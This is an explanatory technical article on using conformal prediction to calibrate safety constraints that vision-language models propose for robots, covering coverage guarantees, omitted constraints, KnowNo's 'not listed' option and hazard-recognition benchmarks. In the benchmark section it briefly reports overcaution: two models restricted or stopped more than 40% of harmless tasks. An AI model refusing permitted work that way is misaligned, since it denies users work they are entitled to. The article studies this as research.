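# Coverage guarantees when a vision-language model proposes its own candidate robot constraints

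## Constraints proposed by a model, and what conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, which contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and co-workers introduced it in 1999, and it works with any model, regardless of its accuracy. Roboticists now apply it to large pretrained models that guide robots. Such a model can propose constraints, which are conditions the robot's motion must satisfy to be safe in a particular room, among particular objects. Conformal prediction picks its answers from a list, but nobody can list every constraint a room might require. If a model writes the list, the correct constraint may be missing, so the 90% guarantee may not hold.

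### A cup of water and a laptop

A kitchen robot must carry a cup of water along a counter, past an open laptop. Before the arm moves, the robot's software sends a camera image to a vision-language model and prompts it to list the constraints that apply. A good reply would include "do not carry the cup above the laptop".

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines a vision-language model as a function that takes visual and textual inputs together and produces text, scores or structured predictions. A visual encoder converts the image into vectors, and a fusion mechanism lets a language model condition on them as it generates words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is a current vision-language model for robots that accepts text, images, video and audio and returns text. Because the output is free text, it can include hazards that no programmer anticipated. Such a model can also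 attach a probability to each of several options, but options with probability 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains on a benchmark of how well the model keeps to physical constraints, which is encouraging, but a benchmark average doesn't give the error rate for this particular kitchen.

The constraint then goes to a safety filter, a module that changes the robot's intended command only as much as needed to satisfy the given constraints. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues built such a filter for a seven-joint arm in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), the source of the cup and laptop example. They gave a language model, GPT-4o, text labels for the carried object and each object nearby. For water and a laptop, it returned the pair "laptop, above", a flag for caution near the laptop, and a flag against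 rotating the cup.

Software turns the pair into a geometric constraint by taking the laptop's points from a 3D map, copying them upward beyond the arm's reach, and fitting a smooth surface around the whole column. The gripper must stay outside this surface. About 45 times a second, the filter chooses, from the joint velocities that satisfy every constraint, the velocity u that minimises ‖u − u_cmd‖², the squared distance from the commanded velocity, plus a penalty on tilting the cup. The caution flag lowers the speed at which the gripper may approach the surface.

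This procedure does not check whether the constraint is the right one. Brunke and colleagues had a person remotely control a robot arm in a scene with a laptop and books. When the gripper was empty, a filter with only geometric constraints (collisions, joint limits) had no violations. When the gripper held a cup of water, the same filter let the arm violate a constraint in 41.90% of time steps, because it had no rule about water above electronics. Adding the semantic constraints reduced the figure to zero. The experiment counted violations of the constraints that the language model had supplied, so it could not detect violations of any constraint the model had omitted.

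On a separate benchmark of more than 50 constraints, a single prompt asking for all of them at once found 78% of the true ones, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. Asking about one pair at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. The team adjusted the final prompt on that same benchmark, so the 99% is probably slightly too high. A wrong constraint makes the robot take a needless detour around the laptop with a dry sponge, but a missing one lets it carry water over the laptop even when the filter works perfectly.

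Newer filters make it easier to change the constraint, which makes choosing it well more important. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), for instance, studies a single learned filter that takes its constraint as a sentence. Earlier filters usually had to be redesigned or retrained for each new specification.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

If a model's suggestions are unreliable, one option is to keep several of them, enough to be fairly sure that the right one is included. Split conformal prediction determines how many to keep. Its basic form assumes one correct answer per scene, so the model must be asked a narrower question: where, relative to the laptop, must the cup not go? The four possible answers are above it, around it, under it, and no restriction. Let x be the scene, y an answer, and f(x)_y the probability that the model gives to y.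 *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Collect N calibration pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). Each is a scene that played no part in training the model, together with its correct answer. These pairs form the calibration set.
2. For each pair compute the nonconformity score sᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ)_yᵢ. The score is large when the model gave the correct answer a low probability.
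3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold q̂.
4. In a new scene x, keep every answer y for which 1 − f(x)_y ≤ q̂. The answers that remain are the prediction set C(x).

The result is a statement about coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer:

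1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(N+1).

The upper bound needs scores without ties; the lower bound does not.

Here is the procedure with numbers, all of them invented. Twenty calibration scenes give these sorted scores:

0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.26, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.72, 0.88.

For 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and the rank is ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19. The nineteenth score is 0.72, so the robot keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.28. For the cup and the laptop, the model assigns 0.58 to "above", 0.31 to "around", 0.07 to "no restriction" and 0.04 to "under", so the prediction set is {above, around}. A cautious robot can enforce both, but doing so requires a wider berth.

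The rank formula uses 21 rather than 20 because it counts the new scene along with the 20 old ones. If the new scene is of the same sort as the old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 21 places when all the scores are ranked together. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when that score is in one of the first 19 places, which has probability 19/21, or about 90.5%.

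A poor model still yields 90% coverage, but with sets so large that they are of little use. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the model's scores were pure noise, the set would be a random sample of the possible answers, just big enough to reach the target coverage. The number of calibration scenes also limits how small α can be. With twenty scenes and α = 0.04, the rank comes to 21, but there are only twenty scores. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, which keeps every answer on the list.

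### What exchangeability requires

The step "equally likely to take any of the 21 places" rests on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Here each variable is a scene with its correct answer. If somebody shuffled the twenty calibration scenes together with the new one, nobody could use their contents to pick out the new one better than by chance. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

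The condition can fail in ordinary ways. Engineers may calibrate on photographs of tidy counters and then send the robot to cluttered ones. They may take all twenty scenes from one trip along one counter, so that the scenes resemble each other far more than they resemble later ones. If they rewrite the prompt after calibration, the old scores come from a different f. If they tune the prompt on the calibration scenes, the model will tend to do better there than elsewhere, and the threshold will come out too strict. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), whose system *CoSMO* maps objects and their safe clearances for a moving robot, note that the data shift as the robot goes from bedroom to kitchen, and also because its safety rules change where it goes.

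### Average coverage and coverage for one calibration set

The 90.5% in the example is an average over both the new scene and the draw of the calibration set. But a robot's owner has only one calibration set and will use it for months. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* ("inductive" is an older term for "split"), treats the average guarantee separately from a guarantee about the calibration set actually in use. Exchangeability is enough for the first, but for the second Vovk assumes independent draws from a single distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the second guarantee requires the quantiles of the calibration scores to settle near the true quantiles, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

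If the scores are independent and have no ties, long-run coverage varies between calibration sets of N scenes according to a Beta(N+1−l, l) distribution, where l is (N+1)α rounded down. Twenty scenes at α = 0.1 give Beta(19, 2), which has a mean of 19/21. About 39% of these calibration sets would give the robot long-run coverage below 90%, and about 7% would give it coverage below 80%. The owner cannot tell from the twenty scores whether their set has low coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates find that with 1,000 calibration scenes, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

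The usual remedy is to calibrate at a stricter level, so that true coverage rarely falls below the target. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this for their planner KnowNo, using 400 scenarios and allowing a 1% chance of a shortfall. With only twenty scenes, even if the robot uses the largest score as its threshold, the chance that true coverage falls below 90% is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

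Neither guarantee applies to each type of scene separately. Suppose nine scenes in ten involve dry objects and the prediction set is always right for those, but it is always wrong for the tenth, where the robot carries a liquid and could spill it on the laptop. Coverage is still 90%, which meets the guarantee. Calibrating separately for liquids and dry objects would fix this, but it would require enough labelled scenes of both.

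### The fixed list of answers

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the possible answers beforehand and that the correct one is among them. The prediction set consists of those y in a label space 𝒴 whose score passes the threshold, and the correct answer Y is an element of 𝒴 by definition. This assumption is harmless for sorting photographs into a thousand known categories, but it is a strong one for a robot's constraints in a kitchen.

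A system that uses a fixed library of rules can miss a constraint because it fails to select the right rule or because the library does not contain one. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test a learned selector on a library of 93 written safety rules. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, it selected 37.48% of the rules that applied. Calibration can help with these selection failures, since a looser threshold brings in more rules, but it cannot help when the library has no rule for a hazard. Wu and colleagues state that a fixed library will not cover every situation.

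Now suppose the vision-language model writes its own list of candidate answers for each scene. For the cup and the laptop, it might return these candidates, with invented probabilities: "do not set the cup down on the keyboard" (0.81), "keep the cup ten centimetres from the screen" (0.10), "move slowly beside the laptop" (0.06) and "no constraint applies" (0.03). If calibration on such lists again produced a threshold of 0.72, only the first candidate would remain in the prediction set. The filter would enforce that constraint while the robot carried the cup thirty centimetres above the keyboard. This error is an omission, meaning that no candidate on the list is correct. Changing the threshold cannot fix it, because even an infinite threshold keeps only the candidates on the list.

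The 0.81 is also misleading, because it is a share of the probability divided among four candidates and would shrink if a better fifth one joined them. Wang and colleagues identify the same problem in semantic maps, where a new label changes how the probabilities normalise, so the old scores no longer match the old threshold. They instead score each label by its distance from the image in the model's embedding space, which does not depend on the other labels. Even so, their coverage guarantee applies only once the vocabulary contains the true label of every safety-relevant spot on the map.

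Omissions also disrupt calibration. Suppose that in one of the twenty labelled scenes the correct answer is "do not carry the cup above the laptop", and the model's list lacks it. Step 2 needs f(x)_y, which does not exist for this y. If the engineers drop the scene, the remaining scenes will all be ones where the list contained the correct answer. The new scene might not be, so exchangeability would be lost. If they instead keep the scene and give it an infinite score, two such scenes among the twenty are enough to make the threshold infinite. The robot then keeps every candidate the model wrote, but the constraint about carrying water above the laptop is still missing.

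## Turning an open-ended space of constraints into a finite list

Someone must decide what counts as an entry in a list of constraints before calibrating the list. "Do not carry the cup above the laptop" is one of an unlimited number of possible sentences about the counter. Each constraint on the list must also be in a form the safety filter can use, usually a function of the robot's position that is positive wherever the robot is allowed to go.

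Engineers can make the space finite in four main ways. They can check a fixed set of relations for every object, fill in a template from a person's sentence, select from a library of written rules, or let the model write freely and then merge sentences that mean the same thing. The choice determines which constraints can appear on the list, and so how much calibration can achieve.

### Fixed relations, checked object by object

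The filter that Brunke and colleagues built uses 12 fixed relations, including "above", "under" and "around". It takes 50 to 200 colour and depth images of the scene as input. Software divides the images into objects, combines the views into one cloud of 3D points per object, and names each object by finding the closest match in ScanNet200, a list of 200 kinds of indoor object. Each prompt gives the language model a short description of the scene and the names of the object in the gripper and one other object, then asks whether a single relation between them would be unsafe, such as the cup of water being above the laptop. The team asks each question several times and takes the majority answer. Further prompts produce the flags for caution and rotation.

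For each object–relation pair that comes out as unsafe, software defines a function h that is zero on the surface around the forbidden region and positive outside it. The filter then allows only those joint velocities for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The gripper may approach quickly while it is far away, but its permitted rate of approach shrinks to zero at the surface. In one demonstration, the caution flag changed α(h) from h² to h²/4, which cut that rate to a quarter.

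Brunke and colleagues use the repeated answers only for a majority vote. Conformal prediction needs a score for each pair, and the share of "unsafe" votes could also serve as that score.

### How quickly the list grows

With r relations and m detected objects, there are rm questions to ask. For example, if a counter holds a laptop, a phone, a toaster, a vase and a cookbook, twelve relations make 60 questions. Brunke and colleagues also tried their filter in a cluttered scene with 17 objects, where twelve relations make 204 questions, not counting repetitions and the questions about caution and rotation.

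Some hazards involve two objects that are both outside the gripper. The arm's elbow might push the vase up against the laptop, for example. If any of the r relations could be dangerous between any ordered pair of objects in the scene, the list gains another rm(m−1) questions, and the total is

rm + rm(m−1) = rm².

That is 300 questions for five objects and 3,468 for 17.

Asking so many questions takes time and makes calibration harder. Several constraints can apply at once, so the correct answer for the whole scene is a subset of the list. Sixty yes-or-no questions have 2⁶⁰ possible subsets, about a billion billion, which is too many to score. The engineers could calibrate each question separately, but if each of the 60 prediction sets may omit the correct answer with probability α′, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 60α′. Keeping this at or below 10% requires α′ = 1/600,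 and the rank formula then gives a finite threshold only with at least 599 calibration scenes. With 300 questions, the minimum is 2,999.

### Templates filled in from a person's sentence

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, start from something a person says to a wheeled robot, such as "Don't go under the standing desk". They give GPT-4o the sentence, a template, a description of what the robot can do, and a few worked examples. The model must fill in five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum forward speed and a maximum turning speed. They also prompt it to ask the user what they meant if the instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another one.

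Two image-segmentation models then locate the object, and software projects its 3D points onto a map of the floor. For each completed template, the filter computes a margin, such as the distance to the object minus the buffer, or the speed limit minus the current speed. It simulates possible sequences of commands a short way into the future and finds the smallest margin along each. The filter allows the planner's command if its margin stays above a threshold. Otherwise, the robot follows the safest sequence the filter found.

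The team gave GPT-4o 12 instructions, five times each. It filled in the template correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. This is a good result for translation, but a person had already thought of each constraint. If nobody mentions the laptop, the list has no entry for it, so the template mostly moves the risk of omission from the model to the user.

Vague instructions are an intermediate case. Given "Fruits can fall from the trees", the model must infer that the robot should avoid the trees. With this instruction and one about being careful near stairs, the simulated robot respected the intended constraint in every run, though it reached its goal in only 60% of them.

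A template with numerical fields gives a finite list of constraints only if the numbers are rounded. For the simulated robot, buffers could go up in steps of 5 centimetres to 1 metre, speeds in steps of 0.1 metres per second to the robot's limit of 1.5, and turning rates in steps of 0.1 radians per second to its limit of 1. Each type of constraint would then have 20 × 15 × 10 = 3,000 versions for every object.

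*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system that needs no numbers from the model because its only kind of constraint is "keep out". An object detector takes the user's sentence and the camera image and draws a box around the thing to avoid. Software projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the forbidden region. The filter then recomputes the positions from which the robot could no longer avoid that region, starting from its previous solution to save time. It overrides the planner before the robot reaches any of those positions.

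### A library of written rules

Wu and colleagues store their constraints as sentences in a library, which they call a constraint space. A vision-language model describes the camera image in words, and software joins this description to the task. A text encoder turns the result into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and does the same for each rule. One small neural network then maps rule i to a point xᵢ, and another maps the task and scene to a plane, given by a vector w and an offset b. The signed distance of the rule from the plane is

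dᵢ = (xᵢ·w + b) / ‖w‖,

and the robot applies every rule for which dᵢ is positive.

The selector uses a plane because a rule can resemble the task without applying to it. When Wu and colleagues picked the same number of rules by similarity alone, they found 24.32% of the applicable ones, compared with 37.48% for the learned selector. The learned selector returned exactly the right set in only 4 of 150 cases. Its cut-off of zero comes from training and carries no guarantee, though a calibrated cut-off could replace it.

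These rules go as text to a planner, not to a motion filter, and the planner writes a sequence of steps such as "grasp" and "put". In one demonstration, a robot had to put a roll of tape on a shelf, and the rules led the planner to first move a nearby pair of scissors into a brush pot. A rule about liquids and electronics might similarly lead it to move the laptop before picking up the cup. But the rule would not stop the arm from swinging the cup over the laptop on the way, and Wu and colleagues state that their system does not replace motion-level safety control.

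Their library can grow. A second vision-language model, the inspector, checks each plan. If it rejects the plan, it lists all the constraints it identifies as applicable, including any the library lacks. New rules join the library once another model approves them. On 30 new scenes, the inspectors supplied about 98% of the relevant rules missing from their input. This figure pools the rules from all the scenes, so it does not measure how often the list for a single scene was complete. On a stricter measure, when an inspector correctly rejected a plan, its entire correction matched the reference in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. This measure also counts mistakes in the corrected plan, so the rules alone were probably complete more often.

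Growth did not bring steady improvement either. When the team ran the whole system through 50 scenes and let it learn as it went, the share of applicable rules it selected rose from zero to 46% after 20 scenes, then fell to 23% after 40. Each figure comes from just ten scenes, and the team attributes the swings to some scenes being harder than others.

### Free text, merged by meaning

The last approach puts the fewest limits on the model. Suppose the robot sends the model the image of the counter five times, asks each time for the most important constraint on carrying the cup, and gets the replies "do not carry the cup above the laptop", "keep the water from passing over the computer", "never hold the cup over the keyboard or screen", "move slowly beside the laptop" and "do not set the cup down on the keyboard". A second model merges the first three, which mean much the same thing. The candidate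 list then has three entries, and the first has a score of 3/5 because it came up in three of the five replies. Merging can lose a constraint. For example, "keep liquids away from electronics" also protects the phone, and merging it with the constraint about the laptop would drop that protection.

The surviving sentences still have to become something the filter can enforce. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a segmentation model finds what a vision-language model's constraints refer to. Software then marks the safe and unsafe cells of a grid, and the filter uses the distance to the boundary between them. The learned filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* takes the sentence itself as input, so the sentence doesn't need translating into geometry.

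A free-text list can stay short no matter how many objects are on the counter. But it is finite only because the robot stopped asking after five replies, and a sixth might have named a new hazard. With the 60 questions about relations, an engineer can at least see exactly what the list covers.

### Where the right constraint gets lost

The first danger is that the robot does not detect an object. If a phone lies under a tea towel, a system that asks about each detected object will never ask about the phone. A wrong name can also cause the system to miss a constraint. Brunke and colleagues' software must give every object one of 200 names, so it might label a drawing tablet as a tray, and the language model would probably not flag water above a tray as unsafe.

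In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), the best open-weight model recognised an average of 39.5% of household hazards from images alone, and the best closed-weight model recognised 52.5%. Adding a description of the scene brought average gains of 22.1% and 40.0% respectively, so many of the misses evidently came from poor perception rather than a lack of knowledge about hazards. Trip and spoilage hazards remained difficult even with the description.

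A list also misses the right constraint if it has no term for the relation involved. Brunke and colleagues mention "blocking" as a relation they would like to add, so "do not block the laptop's air vents" has no natural place among their current 12 relations. The keep-out method is even narrower. When Feng and colleagues compared it with their own system, using the same kind of filter for both, they could not score it on buffer distances or speed limits because it cannot express such constraints.

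Other hazards depend on a state or an event. A full cup is dangerous above a laptop, and a burner is dangerous once somebody turns it on. In *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot has to put an apple on a plate that is inside a cabinet, and it can see that the plate is dirty only after opening the door. A list made from the first image could include "wipe this plate first" only as a guess.

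Lu and colleagues represent such cases by attaching a trigger to each safety condition. Turning on the stove, for example, activates the condition that it must be off again later. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly defines a hazard by both the state of the surroundings and what the agent intends to do. Other systems translate sentences into temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "until". With any of these formats, the robot must still update its list as the scene changes.

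Finally, the model may fail to identify spilled water as a risk, even if the robot detects the laptop and its constraint format includes the word "above".

### Inexpressible and unproposed constraints

These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to separate them formally. Let 𝓕 be the set of all constraints that the chosen format can state, for any object, and let L(x) be the candidate list for scene x. Taking one correct constraint y per scene, as before, the omission rate splits into two parts:

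P(y ∉ L(x)) = P(y ∉ 𝓕) + P(y ∈ 𝓕 and y ∉ L(x)).

The first part covers constraints the format cannot express, such as those that need a relation it lacks. The second covers constraints the format can express but the model did not propose, such as one about an undetected phone.

Better prompts, a better camera or more samples from the model can reduce only the second part. Suppose engineers label 200 scenes and find that the format can't express the right constraint in 12 of them, and that the model fails to propose it in another 18. The omission rate is 15%, and even a perfect model would only reduce it to 6%. To go lower, the engineers need a richer format. Feng and colleagues' template, for instance, has no field for what the robot is carrying. "Keep away from the laptop while carrying a full cup" would have to become "keep away from the laptop", so the robot would also avoid the laptop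 when carrying an empty tray. Adding a field for the carried object would fix this but lengthen the list.

Asking about every pair ensures that no pair is missed because the model didn't think of it. Brunke and colleagues' list includes the question "cup above laptop?" whether or not GPT-4o would have proposed it. If the model wrongly answers that this is safe, the error is in an entry already on the list, and calibration can correct for it with a looser threshold. Covering every pair probably explains much of why asking about one pair at a time found more of the true constraints than a single prompt did. However, that test included only constraint types that their filter supports, so the 99% found by asking about pairs is not evidence about hazards that the format can't express.

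The same problem can arise in any calibration set. If labelers pick the correct constraint for a scene from a menu, they will never record one the format can't express. They should first write the constraint in plain words, then try to fit it into the format.

### How often models miss hazards

*IS-Bench* contains one of the most direct measurements of the hazards models omit. Lu and colleagues built 161 household scenarios with 388 hazards in a physics simulator. Before planning, each model saw the instruction and the initial camera views and had to describe the safety issues to consider. GPT-4 then judged which of the known hazards the description covered.

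The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named 65.7% of them. GPT-4o named 53.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47.0%, and the open-weight models between 27.3% and 51.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result came from images with boxes marking the visible objects. Without the boxes, it named 47.8%.

These are rates per hazard, and the scenarios average 2.4 hazards each. If the misses were independent, even the best model would name every hazard in only about a third of the scenarios. However, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and some hazards emerge only later in the task, so a first look may not reveal them.

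Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could act on hazards once they knew about them. With only a general reminder to be careful, GPT-4o met 61.5% of the safety conditions that were triggered and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 73.5%. When the prompt listed the conditions, the figures rose to 91.2% and 92.2%, so the models' main weakness was recognising hazards.

Newer models have a different problem. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six vision-language models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hazard in the scene. In one task, the model was told to move a knife off a chopping board, but the only free space was a child's toy box. Some versions asked for a single answer, while others had the model control a robot step by step, partly in a simulator. An AI classifier checked whether the model had mentioned the hazard before doing something unsafe.

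In single-answer versions, the models acted unsafely in 21% of episodes, but failed to mention the hazard in only 3% of those. With step-by-step control, they acted unsafely in 43% of episodes and failed to mention the hazard in 32% of those. The models therefore acted unsafely without mentioning the hazard in under 1% of all single-answer episodes and about 14% of all step-by-step ones. Part of this gap comes from the measurement, because in the step-by-step versions the classifier could read only what the model had written up to the unsafe action. The models also differed widely. Claude Fable 5.2 mentioned the hazard in all but one of its unsafe episodes.

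This is fairly good news for systems with a separate safety filter. A model that warns about the toy box and then puts the knife there anyway is a bad controller, but it has supplied the right candidate constraint, which a filter could enforce. The results also suggest asking for constraints in a separate prompt before the robot starts to move, rather than relying on the model to raise them during the task. However, *SayDo* is easier than a real kitchen in one respect, because Alt made sure that the model's input always included the cue revealing the hazard.

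Other recent benchmarks count omissions and wrong choices together, so their headline scores are not omission rates. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,092 single images and 540 image sequences. A model must first choose a type of response, such as proceeding, refusing or proceeding under constraints, then identify the risk and propose a suitable action, with constraints where needed. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right for 56.1% of the single images and 61.5% of the sequences.

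On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response in 72.6% of cases, and in 69.6% it also passed the check on identifying the risk. So when it chose the right type of response, it rarely misunderstood the hazard. But a model that overlooks a hazard will often choose the wrong type of response, and then the benchmark never checks whether it identified the risk. A better clue to overlooked hazards is how often a model proceeded when the task called for constraints, a question or a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 4.6% of such cases and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5%. Both models were also overcautious, restricting or stopping more than 40% of the harmless tasks.

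A response can fully pass *EmbodiSafety* and still omit constraints, because the check on constraints requires it to cover only at least half of those in the reference answer. A model could mention moving slowly, omit the water above the laptop, and still pass. Identifying the risk does not guarantee a good constraint either. In the sequences that called for constraints, GPT-6 Astra's proposed handling failed in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk.

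*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which two robotics models see a still image and an instruction, which is always hazardous, and must decide whether to refuse. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80% of the openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtler trap. RynnBrain refused 56%, 72% and 36%, respectively. The refusal rates don't show whether a model that went ahead missed the hazard or saw it and made the wrong decision. Each figure comes from only five tasks with ten trials each.

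*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) turned hospital injury reports into 319 short written scenarios and asked models to pick the most likely injury from four options. The correct answer was always one of the four, so a model could not leave it off the list. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90% on these questions but named only 65.7% of the hazards in *IS-Bench*, where it had to list them itself. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare exactly; for example, one uses text and the other images. Still, a high score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a model will write a complete list.

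Jindal and colleagues also ran a test in which the prompt stated the constraint, for example that the robot could not lift anything over 20 kilograms. The models had to point to objects in an image that were safe to handle. They violated the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Since the prompt had already given them the constraint, the errors came from applying it to the objects in the image.

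## Multiple-choice calibration with a "not listed" option

One remedy for omissions is to add a "not listed" option to every candidate list. This option is correct when none of the other candidates is, so every list contains a correct answer. Ren and colleagues brought this method to robot planning with KnowNo. They used it to choose the next step of a task, but the same procedure can be used to choose a constraint.

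### How KnowNo builds and calibrates its list

One of KnowNo's kitchen scenes has two drawers and a counter holding a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi. The user says, "Put the Coke in the drawer please."

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four candidate steps that differ in meaning.
2. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and labels them A to E.
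3. The model reads the labelled list and must reply with a single letter. Its probabilities for the five letters, scaled to add up to 1, serve as f(x)_y.
4. Engineers repeat this for 400 calibration scenes in which a person has marked the correct letter. They compute the scores 1 − f(x)_y and the threshold q̂ in the usual way.
5. In a new scene, the robot keeps every letter whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. If a single plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a person to choose.

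Ren and colleagues call the extra option E, although the shuffling can give it any letter.

The model scores each option's letter rather than its full text because a sentence's probability is the product of its parts' probabilities, so longer sentences tend to score lower. In a simulated task whose options varied a lot in length, scoring whole sentences raised the average prediction set size from 2.17 options to 4.06. The robot then asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time when the model scored letters.

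Suppose the model again writes its four candidates for the cup and the laptop and omits the one about carrying water above the laptop. With E on the list, it might give 0.52 to "do not set the cup down on the keyboard", 0.34 to E, and 0.14 to the other three together (invented numbers). With the earlier threshold of 0.72, the prediction set contains the keyboard constraint and E, so the robot asks a question. Without E, it would have enforced the keyboard constraint and carried the water over the laptop.

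E also repairs the calibration set. If the list for a calibration scene lacks the correct answer Y, the person marks E, which has an ordinary finite score. Engineers no longer have to drop the scene or give it an infinite score. Formally, let Y′ equal Y when Y is on the list, and E when it is not. Y′ is always one of the five options, so conformal prediction guarantees

P(Y′ ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee covers Y′ rather than Y, so when the correct constraint is missing, a prediction set that includes E counts as a success even though the robot still doesn't have the constraint.

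### What the person must supply

When the correct answer is E ("not listed") and the prediction set includes it, the person has to state the right action. If the correct answer is not in the set, the person halts the robot. The robot must also ask for help when the set contains only E, because E is not a plan it can carry out. If nobody is there to answer, the robot needs a fallback.

KnowNo's users can answer its questions easily because they know what they want, such as which drawer they meant. A question about a missing safety constraint is harder because the person may not have noticed the hazard either. They would have to see that the cup is about to pass over the laptop, or know that two cleaning products should not be mixed. They would also have to describe the constraint in a form the safety filter can use.

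Ren and colleagues prove that if a person always gives correct help, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − α of new tasks, with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set. To guarantee 85% at that confidence with 400 scenes, engineers must calibrate at about 89%. The proof also assumes that new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes, that the text describes everything relevant in the scene, and that the robot can carry out whichever plan it selects. A vision-language model that misses the laptop would violate the second of these assumptions.

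Each step of a multi-step task changes what the robot sees next, so KnowNo scores a whole calibration task by its worst step, the one where the correct option had the lowest probability. The resulting threshold covers every step of a new task at once with probability 1 − α. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later method for fine-tuning robot planners, uses the same worst-step calibration.

### KnowNo's results

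In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on instructions that were vague about an object's name, a number or a position. With a target success rate of 85% and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to the target than those of the five methods compared with it. The robot asked for help in 18% of scenes with a vague name, 69% with a vague position and 79% with a vague number.

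Ren and colleagues then tested KnowNo on real robots. In one experiment, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the prompt. The target success rate was 75%. KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%. It needed help at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, the robot completed the task in 38%.

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo received some instructions that were hazardous if misread, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of the two bowls was metal. It planned correctly in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but completed the task in only 76%, mainly because its low-level actions worked about 86% of the time. It asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which adds options until their uncalibrated probabilities reach a fixed total, planned equally well but needed help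 in 81% of trials.

The team also tried GPT-3.5 as the planner, without running it on the robot. It was biased toward the letters D and E over A and B. It still planned correctly 87% of the time, but calibration compensated for the worse model with more requests for help. The average prediction set grew from 2.22 options to 2.50, and the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Shuffling spread the "not listed" option across all five letters, so the bias toward E was not a bias toward that option. If "not listed" had always come last, the two biases would have been impossible to separate.

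These success rates are averages over every kind of scene, so they do not show how often the prediction set included "not listed" when that was the correct answer.

### Judging sampled movements

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out a plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) makes that ability part of the calibrated question. In its system, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, a learned control policy proposes K = 10 sequences of movements. A world model, a network trained to predict future camera images, predicts the outcome of each sequence. A vision-language model describes each outcome in a sentence such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Software merges sentences with the same meaning and adds "none of the above" as an option. A second vision-language model then gives each option a probability.

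"None of the above" here means that all the sampled movements would fail to do what the user asked. The cause may be a gap in the robot's skills, so an answer in words might not be enough to fix it. The robot therefore has three possible responses:

- If the prediction set contains one movement and nothing else, the robot executes it.
- If the set contains more than one option, the robot asks the user a question, updates the instruction with the reply and judges the options again.
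- If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control. It then uses the corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the original policy. The engineers recalibrate afterwards, because the policy now proposes different movements.

Several options can be correct at once. If the user says "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins, both count. For a task with M decisions, where Yᵢ* is the set of correct options at decision i, the nonconformity score is

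s = 1 − minᵢ min_{y ∈ Yᵢ*} f(xᵢ)_y.

This is the score of the least probable correct option anywhere in the task. A threshold computed from it keeps all the correct options with probability at least 1 − α. KnowNo instead uses the most probable correct option at each step, so each of its sets needs to contain only one correct option.

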